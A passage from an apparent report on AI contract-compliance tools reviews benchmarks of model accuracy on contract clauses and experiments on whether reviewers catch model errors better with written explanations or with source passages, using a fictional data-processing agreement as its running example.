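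Singh and colleagues used these maps to build ACE, a benchmark of 4,700 invented cases based on 633 real contracts. Each case describes what a party did, and the model must decide whether the party complied, broke the contract or did something the given clauses don't govern. Many cases are deliberately misleading. A party may comply in a way that looks careless, or break the contract with a sensible excuse. A legal expert agreed with 46 of 50 labels.

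Five open models scored between 34.5 and 56.8 per cent. A model that answered "compliant" every time would also score 34.5 per cent. After training on ACE cases with worked reasoning from a larger model, all five scored between 73.9 and 78.9 per cent. The five models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the large models that a compliance vendor would use today would perform, although the paper describes the five as state of the art before this training.

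Large models do much better on nested exceptions when they are given the rules. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft, and it failed each of the other seven on all ten further tries. By April its error rate on the same cases had fallen from about 10 to 1.5 per cent, under the same model name. GPT-5.4's accuracy on insurance wording rose from 96.6 to 100 per cent. Simpson and colleagues sell a rule engine that competes with such models, which gives them a reason to stress the failures, but their April figures favour the models. Because a model can change like this without announcement, a buyer can't rely on an old accuracy test.

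Results on contracts are less even. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 87.8 per cent of the 580 questions in *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, ChatGPT-5.3 72.9 per cent and Gemini 3 65.2 per cent. Errors became more common as the contracts grew more complex. Newer models have clearly improved at combining clauses, but finding the clauses may now be harder than combining them. Alder's tool, for example, would first have had to find Annex B. ACE doesn't test this step, because the model receives the relevant clauses with each case.

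A correct verdict doesn't show that the model considered every exception, either. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether models that gave the right answer also stated the grounds that the rules required. In one example, a model correctly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline that a valid waiver had removed. The proper ground was that the policy didn't cover the loss. Across six models, 40.2 per cent of the correct answers had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. The best of eighteen automatic evaluators scored 57 per cent at telling the complete answers from the incomplete ones, where guessing would score 50. The standard was strict, since an answer could fail it and still contain enough to prove the verdict. But unless the justification mentions an exception, a reviewer can't tell whether the model considered and rejected it or overlooked it.

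### A search for contrary evidence

Alder's tool needs to search separately for text that would overturn its verdict, using a different question from the first search. Asking again whether the agreement contains the deletion duty would only lead back to clause 8.2.

The search could work like this:

1. A fresh run of the model receives the question "What here would let the processor keep personal data after the services end?" It doesn't see the first verdict or the passage behind it.
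2. The model answers the question for each clause and annex separately.
3. The tool collects the definitions of any terms in the passages it found, and every rule about which part of the agreement prevails.
4. If there are passages on both sides, the tool withholds "satisfied" until it has applied those rules. If they don't settle the conflict, the verdict is "unclear".

On the deletion criterion, the lawyer would then see the conflict on one screen:

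| Supports "satisfied" | Counts against it | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 8.2: Tarn deletes or returns all Personal Data when the services end | Annex B, paragraph 4: Tarn keeps payroll archives for seven years "for product development" | Clause 1.4: the annexes prevail over the main text |

The third column is essential because the same two passages would support the opposite verdict if clause 1.4 gave precedence to the main text. The prompt in *Inject or Navigate?* has the model name the controlling document and explain the choice. It also has the model treat later amendments as overriding earlier documents and specific provisions as usually overriding general ones. These precedence rules are reasonable defaults, but a tool should apply the contract's own rule first and quote it.

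When the search finds nothing, the middle column should list the places searched, as in the display for sub-processors. If the column were empty, the lawyer again could not tell whether the tool had read Annex B.

Some evidence suggests that a second, independent search reduces errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli built a system in which one run of a model challenges each extracted clause, another defends it using only exact quotations, and a third, the Verifier, searches the contract independently. On 120 contracts, with a fairly small model, this cut the number of invented clauses by 45 per cent. However, the Verifier checks whether a clause is present, so it would confirm clause 8.2, and that confirmation would block any change from "present" to "absent". Copying the design unchanged would therefore preserve the tool's error on deletion. To catch that error, the independent search has to look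 for permission to keep data.

A contrary search also raises false alarms. For example, a storage schedule may list tax records that the law requires Tarn to keep, and the lawyer would have to dismiss those entries. Doing so takes seconds when the passage includes the reason for storage, far less time than rereading the agreement.

### Passages that are no longer in force

Suppose Alder and Tarn had signed an amendment last spring that removed paragraph 4 from Annex B. The contrary search would then find a real, relevant passage that no longer applied. Companies often keep a register of amendments to prevent this, but registers have gaps.

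In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied how such gaps affect models that review other models' answers. They used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced. Each reviewing model saw an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In most conditions, it also saw a line from a status record. They removed sentences that announced the replacement, so the models had to infer it.

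With a correct record, the models caught the outdated citation in 47 or 48 of the 48 cases, much as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught for each way of presenting the record.

| Model | Texts only, no record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
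|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the faulty record than with no record. The wording "No replacement recorded" was literally true but barely helped. In most of the misses, the models made no comment, so a reviewer would have had no hint that the texts and the record disagreed. When the researchers added a way to report such a conflict, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, but the other three models used it in three cases at most.

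When the faulty record carried a warning, three models again caught most of the outdated standards it had led them to miss, but GPT-5.5 also raised more false alarms. Shah and colleagues had included 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of these outdated when it had only the texts, none when it had the faulty record without a warning, and eight when the record carried a warning. The warning seems to have made the models ignore the record rather than weigh it against the texts.

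A better design runs the two checks separately. Ordinary software looks up the passage in the register, the model compares the documents without seeing the register, and the tool reports any disagreement. In this experiment, the lookup would have caught the 24 replacements still in the record, and Gemini or GPT-5.5 would have caught 23 of the other 24 from the texts, for a total of 47 out of 48. When the models were shown the faulty record, Gemini caught 25 and GPT-5.5 caught 33. The reviewer would have to resolve about six to eight false alarms for every 48 documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

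Replacements may be harder to spot in contracts than in internet standards. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, which made the replacement easier to spot. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of the other 15, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. A contract amendment may look nothing like the agreement it changes, and it may replace only one paragraph, a case the study didn't test.

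The lawyer should therefore see each passage's status together with its source. For paragraph 4, the display could read, "Annex B, signed version. Register: no amendment recorded. Contract folder: a later letter may remove this paragraph [link]."

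## Explanation or source passages: which helps people catch errors

Three experiments have compared written explanations directly with passages from the source. In all three, people who read an explanation caught fewer errors than people who read passages. None used contracts, but the participants, like reviewers, had to decide whether a statement was correct with help from a model that was sometimes wrong.

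### True or false claims from Wikipedia

In the earliest of the three, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true and half false. The claims came from a game in which players used Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

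The workers formed five groups of 16. One group saw only the claim, and another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search program. A third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which gave a verdict and reasons based on the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and the fifth saw the explanation together with the paragraphs.

People judged 74 per cent of claims correctly with explanations, 73 per cent with passages and 59 per cent with the claim alone. They needed about one minute per claim with explanations and about two and a half with passages. These averages favour explanations, but the results change when the claims are divided by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. The table shows how often people judged each kind of claim correctly.

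| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

For people who read the explanation, the last column is the detection rate. They caught about a third of ChatGPT's errors, fewer than they would have caught by guessing at random. The passage group saw no verdict to overturn, so its 54 per cent instead shows how hard these claims were to judge even with the source. The percentages are rough, because each person saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT had misjudged. The last row is one of several tests of explanations and passages together. *Show me the evidence* (2026) is another.

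ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78 per cent of the claims. Someone who accepted them all would have been more accurate than the average person in either main group, so neither format produced complementary performance.

Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely became suspicious. When they did catch an error, the most common reason (41 per cent of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Current models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give readers fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

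Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance but also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Readers had to choose the more convincing side, and ChatGPT could make up facts for the wrong one. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument against the claim correctly put him fifth, but the argument for it repeated that he was third, and some readers believed the false argument.

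Source passages and explanations based on them can both omit necessary evidence. For 18.5 per cent of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed. People were less accurate on those claims, whichever kind of help they had, and ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80 to 68 per cent. If a search misses Annex B in Alder's agreement, both the list of passages and an explanation based on that list will leave it out.

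### Accepting or rejecting a model's answers

In the experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, everyone saw the model's answer and had to accept or reject it, as a compliance reviewer does. The participants were 162 American adults recruited online, in three groups of 54. For each of three popular articles on threatened animals, a table gave five answers: where the study took place, which digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

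The first group could open the whole article as a PDF and search it. The second group could open the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer and its field name. The third group could open an explanation written by a small language model. The second and third groups could not see the article itself.

| Measure | Whole document | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
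| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the model's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in acceptance were statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not. The differences in acceptance matter more because a perfect reviewer would have accepted 70 per cent of the answers.

Accuracy and acceptance together determine the detection rate. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that a group rejected and *u* the share of right answers that it rejected. Then

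accuracy = 0.7(1 − *u*) + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7(1 − *u*) + 0.3(1 − *d*).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *u* and gives

*d* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

For the passage group, *d* is 0.5 + (0.831 − 0.647) / 0.6, or about 0.81. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| Derived rate | Whole document | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
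| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These rates come from the calculation above, not from the paper, and they assume that exactly 30 per cent of each group's answers were wrong. If 27 or 33 per cent were wrong, the detection rates would change by only about three percentage points. In Irons and colleagues' own analysis of the wrong answers, the explanation group also did significantly worse than the other two, by 1.78 standard deviations against the passage group and 1.18 against the whole-document group. The difference between 74 and 81 per cent is too uncertain to conclude that three passages are better than the whole document.

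This pattern did not show in overall accuracy because people with explanations rarely rejected a right answer. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if the tool made fewer mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong and the rates stayed the same, reviewers with explanations would miss about 60 errors and overturn 17 right verdicts, while those with passages would miss 19 errors and overturn 143 right verdicts. The explanation group would be 92 per cent accurate and the passage group 84 per cent, even though the explanation group would miss about three times as many errors.

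With those numbers, passages are the better choice if missing an error is at least about three times as bad as overturning a right verdict. For Alder, wrongly overturning "satisfied" might mean sending Tarn an unnecessary question, while missing the deletion error means signing an agreement that breaks the law. The passage group's many wrong rejections may also be avoidable. Irons and colleagues speculate that people tended to reject an answer when the passages weren't enough to check it. A link to the full document would let a reviewer look further before deciding.

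On simple answers, such as the study's location, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. On answers that combined several facts, people with the whole document were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could have been due to chance. People with explanations accepted these longer answers especially often.

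One article described feeding predators to protect the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The correct main finding was that nest predation fell from 53 to 22 per cent and the number of chicks per hen rose by 130 per cent. The wrong version gave a 35 per cent rise in breeding success and a 70 per cent drop in predator sightings. A reader has to compare several numbers to notice the error, and a confident explanation makes it tempting to skip the comparison. Many compliance verdicts are similarly long because they combine several sub-requirements.

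The explanations raised people's trust in the system that produced the answers, but people trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the PDF. People who trusted the answers more also accepted more of them. A designer can't detect this problem by asking reviewers whether they trust the explanations. Asking how sure they are of their decisions wouldn't help either, because average confidence was almost the same in all three groups.

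### Planted errors and one-sided explanations

Two features of the CSIRO study probably exaggerate the gap between passages and explanations. First, the researchers seeded all the wrong answers. The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers asked it for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited them to match the style of the correct ones. One of these put a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. An error like that has no basis in the article, so a reader with the relevant paragraphs can spot it easily. Alder's deletion verdict is harder to catch because clause 8.2 does support it. The passage group's 81 per cent is therefore probably too high for errors of omission.

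The second is the prompt for the explanations, which told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate" whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to think they were reading an independent review. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and the explanation probably pointed out the error in some of the 40 per cent that people caught. Explanations from a model told to look for faults might have helped more. But a compliance tool that reaches a verdict and then justifies it does much the same thing as the model in this study.

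### Ten conditions for fact-checkers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, avoided both problems by using a model's real errors. Their team at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers to users. Trained fact-checkers established whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers then compared how well a checking model and ordinary online workers did the same task.

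The checking model, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each. It quotes relevant passages, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

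The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the model was right on only 60.5 per cent of them. Ten separate groups, averaging about 70 people, each worked under a different condition. One group had only its own web searches, and the other nine also saw various parts of the model's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in five of the conditions.

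| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

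The 45 per cent figure is calculated from the rest of its row and the model's 60.5 per cent accuracy. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

The third and fourth rows give the clearest comparison in the three experiments, because both groups saw quotations and search results but only one also saw the model's conclusions. Seeing the conclusions raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. People with explanations caught about 35 per cent of the model's errors in Si and colleagues' study, 40 per cent in the CSIRO study and 45 per cent here. These figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the tasks and models differed, but in each study people did worse on the model's errors than they would have without the explanation.

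A verdict without reasons caused a smaller fall in accuracy on the model's errors, which was not statistically significant. When the verdict came with a confidence score, the fall was significant, even though the scores on these sentences were all 62 per cent or lower. Low scores evidently did not make people careful enough. The two opposing outputs didn't lead to overreliance, but they didn't help either. They contained twice as much text as any other display, so raters may have ignored them.

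Jain and colleagues warned raters in several places that the model's output could be misleading, and in a further test they doubled the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80 per cent accuracy. The pay incentive raised unaided accuracy on the sentences the model had got wrong from 61 to 67 per cent, but people who saw the model's full reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. A notice on Alder's screen about automation bias would probably have little effect.

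Raters were slower with any of the nine forms of help than without the model, and slowest with search results alone. Without passages, contract reviewers would have to read the whole agreement, so passages are more likely to save them time, as they did in the CSIRO study.

The group that saw quotations without conclusions had to decide for itself whether a sentence was accurate. A compliance tool normally shows its verdict, and these results don't show that quotations work as well when the verdict is visible. The CSIRO study is better evidence, because its passage group saw the model's answer and still caught most of the errors. A tool could also hide its verdict until the reviewer has read the passages and made an initial decision.

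### A test in which explanations helped

Explanations did better in an experiment on logic questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly. Each group of 20 people saw the model's answers in a different form.

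| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

To correct a wrong answer, people had to choose the right option, which is harder than just rejecting the model's choice. People who saw the model's explanation corrected wrong answers most often and were the only group to beat the model's own score of 60 per cent. Such complementary performance with a written explanation is unexpected given the three experiments that compared explanations with passages.

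A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains, in a few lines, all the information needed to answer it, so people could check each step of the explanation against the text in front of them. The CSIRO group given explanations couldn't do this because they couldn't see the article. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether this was the reason. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting errors, so one of them may be a mistake. Each group had 20 people, so the result needs repeating.

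Explanations didn't help with visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. People who saw the model's written explanation corrected 16 per cent of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not significant. In a separate experiment with 27 people, seeing the model's answer to such puzzles raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent. Adding an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate.

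Alder's criterion on documented instructions resembles the LSAT questions more than the puzzles. With clause 3 next to the justification, the lawyer can check in a minute whether the clause meets each element of the duty as claimed. The deletion criterion is different because the decisive text is in an annex that the justification doesn't mention. An explanation is therefore safest when the screen also shows all the relevant text, but a tool can't always detect whether it has found all of it.

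### Sending only uncertain verdicts to people

A company could avoid some of these difficulties by having people check only the model's low-confidence verdicts. *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (2023) describes a tool that collects facts from British judges' sentencing remarks. A person confirms each fact from short snippets and can open more of the text if necessary. To save time, the tool can also send people only the low-confidence facts. According to the paper, this often brings little benefit unless the confidence is well calibrated, so that, for example, facts given 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.

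Jain and colleagues tested this kind of routing on their 1,918 sentences. They kept the model's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used a majority vote of several human raters for the remaining 280 sentences.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with unaided people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| Model, with people who saw search results and quotations on those 280 | 91.3% |

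Both combinations were more accurate than the model alone, which was more accurate than people alone. All of the gain came from the 280 sentences, 15 per cent of the total. On these, the model was right 60.5 per cent of the time, the unaided majority vote 71.3 per cent and the majority vote with evidence 84.5 per cent.

Routing also limits how many errors people can catch. Based on the reported percentages, the model made about 236 errors, 111 of them in the 280 uncertain sentences. Nobody checked the other 125, so even perfect raters could have caught only 47 per cent of the model's errors.

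Alder's deletion error would probably have escaped review as well. If only one run in five found Annex B, the confidence in "satisfied" would still be 0.8, above the 0.62 threshold, and the lawyer would never see the verdict. In a compliance tool, a single run that finds contrary evidence should be enough to send the verdict to a person. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the confident verdicts, because otherwise nobody would know how many of them are wrong.

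The reliability of a tool's confidence scores depends on how they are calculated. Agreement among 50 runs was fairly well calibrated in the DeepMind study, but running a model 50 times on every criterion takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues tried three measures that need less: the probability the model assigned to its own words, the confidence it stated, and the probability it assigned to the statement that its answer was correct. None reliably identified the answers that needed a warning. A buyer should ask how often a tool's verdicts are right at each confidence level on documents like the buyer's own.

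Routing can also raise accuracy without catching more errors. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy in their puzzle experiment would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent if the model's answer had stood whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second. But the share of errors that people corrected would have fallen from 37.5 to 31.2 per cent, because some errors would never have reached them. The gain would have come from preventing people from overturning right answers. A company that mainly wants to catch violations should therefore look at accuracy and the share of errors corrected separately.

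Routing would probably work somewhat less well in practice than both studies suggest. Cohen and colleagues worked out their rule after the experiment, and Jain and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they tested it on. A company should set the threshold on one set of documents and test it on another.

### What changed with practice

The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as the DeepMind raters gained experience. Jain and colleagues ran a third wave of experiments with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking. Unaided individuals judged 82.7 per cent of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, their accuracy rose from 67.3 per cent in the second wave to 74.1 per cent in the third.

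Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to these more experienced raters. The model's full output, which included its reasoning, verdicts and confidence score, reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. With routing, majority votes brought accuracy on all sentences to 90.3 per cent for unaided raters, 90.5 per cent for raters with quotations and 88.9 per cent for raters with the full output.

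Much of the earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent may therefore be due to practice rather than the evidence. The 89.3 per cent came from the first wave, but the experiment that produced the 91.3 per cent was open to people who had already taken part. In that later experiment, individual raters who saw evidence were right on 75.1 per cent of the uncertain sentences, hardly more than the 74.1 per cent that unaided raters reached in the third wave. The second wave gives stronger support for the idea that quotations help beginners, because its groups worked at the same time and no one was in more than one group.

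Almost everyone in these experiments was a paid online worker without expertise in the subject. A data protection lawyer who reviews agreements every week is more like the third-wave raters, and may need less help judging a passage once it has been found. But the lawyer still has to find paragraph 4 of Annex B, and how well people search the web doesn't show how well they can find a passage in a long contract. Trials with trained reviewers are better evidence of how experts respond. A company that chooses a display by testing it on new staff should repeat the test after a few months, because the DeepMind raters' need for help changed as they learned the task.

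## Showing both: order, layout and what readers open

People who get a written explanation along with the source often read less of the source. Whether they then accept more wrong verdicts seems to depend on details such as how far away the source is and whether the explanation quotes it.

### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues tested this with 208 online workers. Each person judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. The screen showed a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened short evidence documents in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim and could either use the verdict or choose to "do more research".

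The three groups differed only in the text next to the verdict. One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of what made the model more or less certain. The control group read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

| Measure | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
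| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

Explanations made people much less likely to open everything, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts (p = 0.307 in a later version of the study, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

This doesn't prove that explanations are harmless. The control group and the verdict group each made 276 decisions about wrong verdicts. If those decisions were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the 4-point difference between the groups would run from about −4 to +12 points. Explaining the verdict could therefore still lead people to accept up to about 12 more of every 100 wrong verdicts.

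Participants also reported what they had based each decision on. They agreed with the model 50 per cent of the time when they had used the evidence and 64 per cent when they hadn't. The evidence may not have caused this difference, because people who trusted the model less used the evidence more. The figures also combine the model's right and wrong verdicts.

The question on the screen affected what people read. In early pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the model. The researchers wanted people to consider the model's output, so they asked whether to use its verdict instead and added the time limit. A compliance tool should ask about the requirement itself, because "May Tarn keep any data after the services end?" is more likely to get Alder's lawyer to read the agreement than "Accept this verdict?"

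### Links to outside pages

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) put the sources behind links. The study gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The responses included an explanation, three links to web pages, both or neither.

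| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

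Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source, and people opened at least one link in only 26 per cent of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who ignored the links and 19.5 per cent when there were none. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, although the pages were real and mostly accurate. One likely reason is that the links opened whole web pages, so readers still had to find the relevant sentence.

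Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources or an explanation, 65.3 per cent of responses included a follow-up question. This fell to 47.1 per cent with sources and 25.6 per cent with both sources and an explanation.

Which format is better depends on how often the assistant is right. By the percentages in the table, sources alone give slightly higher accuracy when Theta is right half the time. If people's behaviour stayed the same, adding the explanation would give higher accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. With an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy would be 74 per cent with both and 69 per cent with sources alone. But people would catch only 23 per cent of its errors with both, compared with 32 per cent with sources alone.

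### Why the results differ from earlier experiments

In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw only an explanation couldn't open the article to check it, while Warren and colleagues' participants could open the evidence. But access to the source can't be the whole reason, because Si and colleagues' combined group and Jain and colleagues' raters saw evidence together with the model's reasoning and still missed more than half of the model's errors.

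Part of the difference comes from the comparison groups. Si and colleagues and the DeepMind team compared people who saw a verdict with reasons to people who saw evidence but no verdict. In Warren and colleagues' study, everyone saw the verdict, so differences between the groups reflect only the effect of the explanation. Kim and colleagues' data allow the same comparison. In their study, adding an explanation to an answer with sources raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points, which is within the range that Warren and colleagues' results allow, so the two studies may not disagree.

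Checking was also easier in Warren and colleagues' study because the documents were short and the explanations quoted them. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model labelled this false, and its explanation quoted a passage stating that a windmill on a good site could do so in three years or less. A reader could find those words in the evidence box within seconds. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

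Rejecting a verdict was also easier than in Kim and colleagues' study, where participants had to choose an answer. A person could choose to "do more research" without knowing what was wrong, so the share of wrong verdicts that people declined to use, between 60 and 68 per cent, is not strictly a detection rate. For Alder, a "needs another look" button would probably produce more rejections than a button that changes "satisfied" to "not satisfied", but somebody would still have to find the error.

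Warren and colleagues warn that people may be less alert to misused evidence when the documents are longer or more complex. Readers also wouldn't find the deletion error by comparing the justification with the linked passage, clause 8.2, because the two would match exactly.

### Beside the verdict or behind a link

Only three of Warren and colleagues' 208 participants never opened a document, while most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked a link. The tasks differed, so the effort of reaching the source may not explain the whole difference. But opening a box in the same window takes less effort than visiting another website, and reading a passage that is already displayed takes even less. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or placing them above the explanation, though they didn't test either.

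Commercial products differ widely in how they present sources. Consensus, a chatbot for finding information, and the "Double-check response" feature of Google's Gemini both show evidence in the same window as the answer, according to Warren and colleagues. In the summer of 2024, Kim and colleagues sent the same prompts to two other assistants. Perplexity returned five to ten sources with each answer, while ChatGPT returned none, even with web browsing on. Both assistants may behave differently now.

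These are general-purpose products that have to link to many outside pages. A document-review tool already holds the document, so it can open it at the exact sentence. A buyer can test this in a few minutes by clicking several verdicts, including one based on a table and one based on an annex. If a click opens only the file or its first page, reviewers will probably stop using the links.

Highlighting text is not enough to make people check it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring when given different kinds of AI help. People made more wrong decisions with a wrong suggestion than with no suggestion, whether the suggestion was a label alone or came with written reasoning or highlights. The highlights had no notable effect on overreliance.

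### What the reviewer sees first

A summary influences people more when they read it before the source. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products from Amazon, then both an AI summary of customer reviews and a selection of the reviews. Half saw the summary first and half saw the reviews first, and they rated the product again after each step. The researchers had reversed the judgements in some summaries, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

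On a five-point scale, the summary moved people's opinion of the product in its direction by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 points when it came second. The effect of the reviews was similar in either position. When the two conflicted, people followed the reviews more and rated them as more helpful. People often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

The experiment can't show which order leads to fewer mistakes, because no opinion about a dog leash is correct or incorrect. It does suggest that putting the passages first would weaken a misleading justification without making the evidence less persuasive, and that evidence can correct a bad first impression if people read it. But Wang and colleagues showed everyone both texts, and a lawyer who sees a convincing justification first may never open the passages.

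Showing the verdict first can also make reviewers less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people said "I don't know" far less often when they could see AI advice. Paying them for accuracy made them override the advice more often, but "I don't know" answers didn't return to their earlier level. On Alder's security criterion, where "unclear" is a reasonable verdict, a tool that opened with "satisfied" could push the lawyer towards a firm answer that the agreement doesn't support.

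### The reviewer's own answer first

A stricter design hides the verdict until the reviewer has recorded an answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, automatic response. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective versions the lowest ratings.

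The most recent experiment found a large benefit. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two puzzles that tend to mislead intuition, including the Monty Hall problem, about whether to switch doors in a game show. Some people had no help, some could consult ChatGPT from the start, and some first saw the puzzle without help and could then consult ChatGPT and change their answer.

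| Condition | Correct answers | Prompts used per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33.0% | None available |
| ChatGPT available at once | 48.8% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then ChatGPT | 66.7% | 1.33 |

In the last group, only 38.5 per cent of the first answers were correct, so the improvement came after people could consult ChatGPT. This group also consulted it about twice as often as the group that had it from the start. Trying the puzzle alone may have shown them that they needed help.

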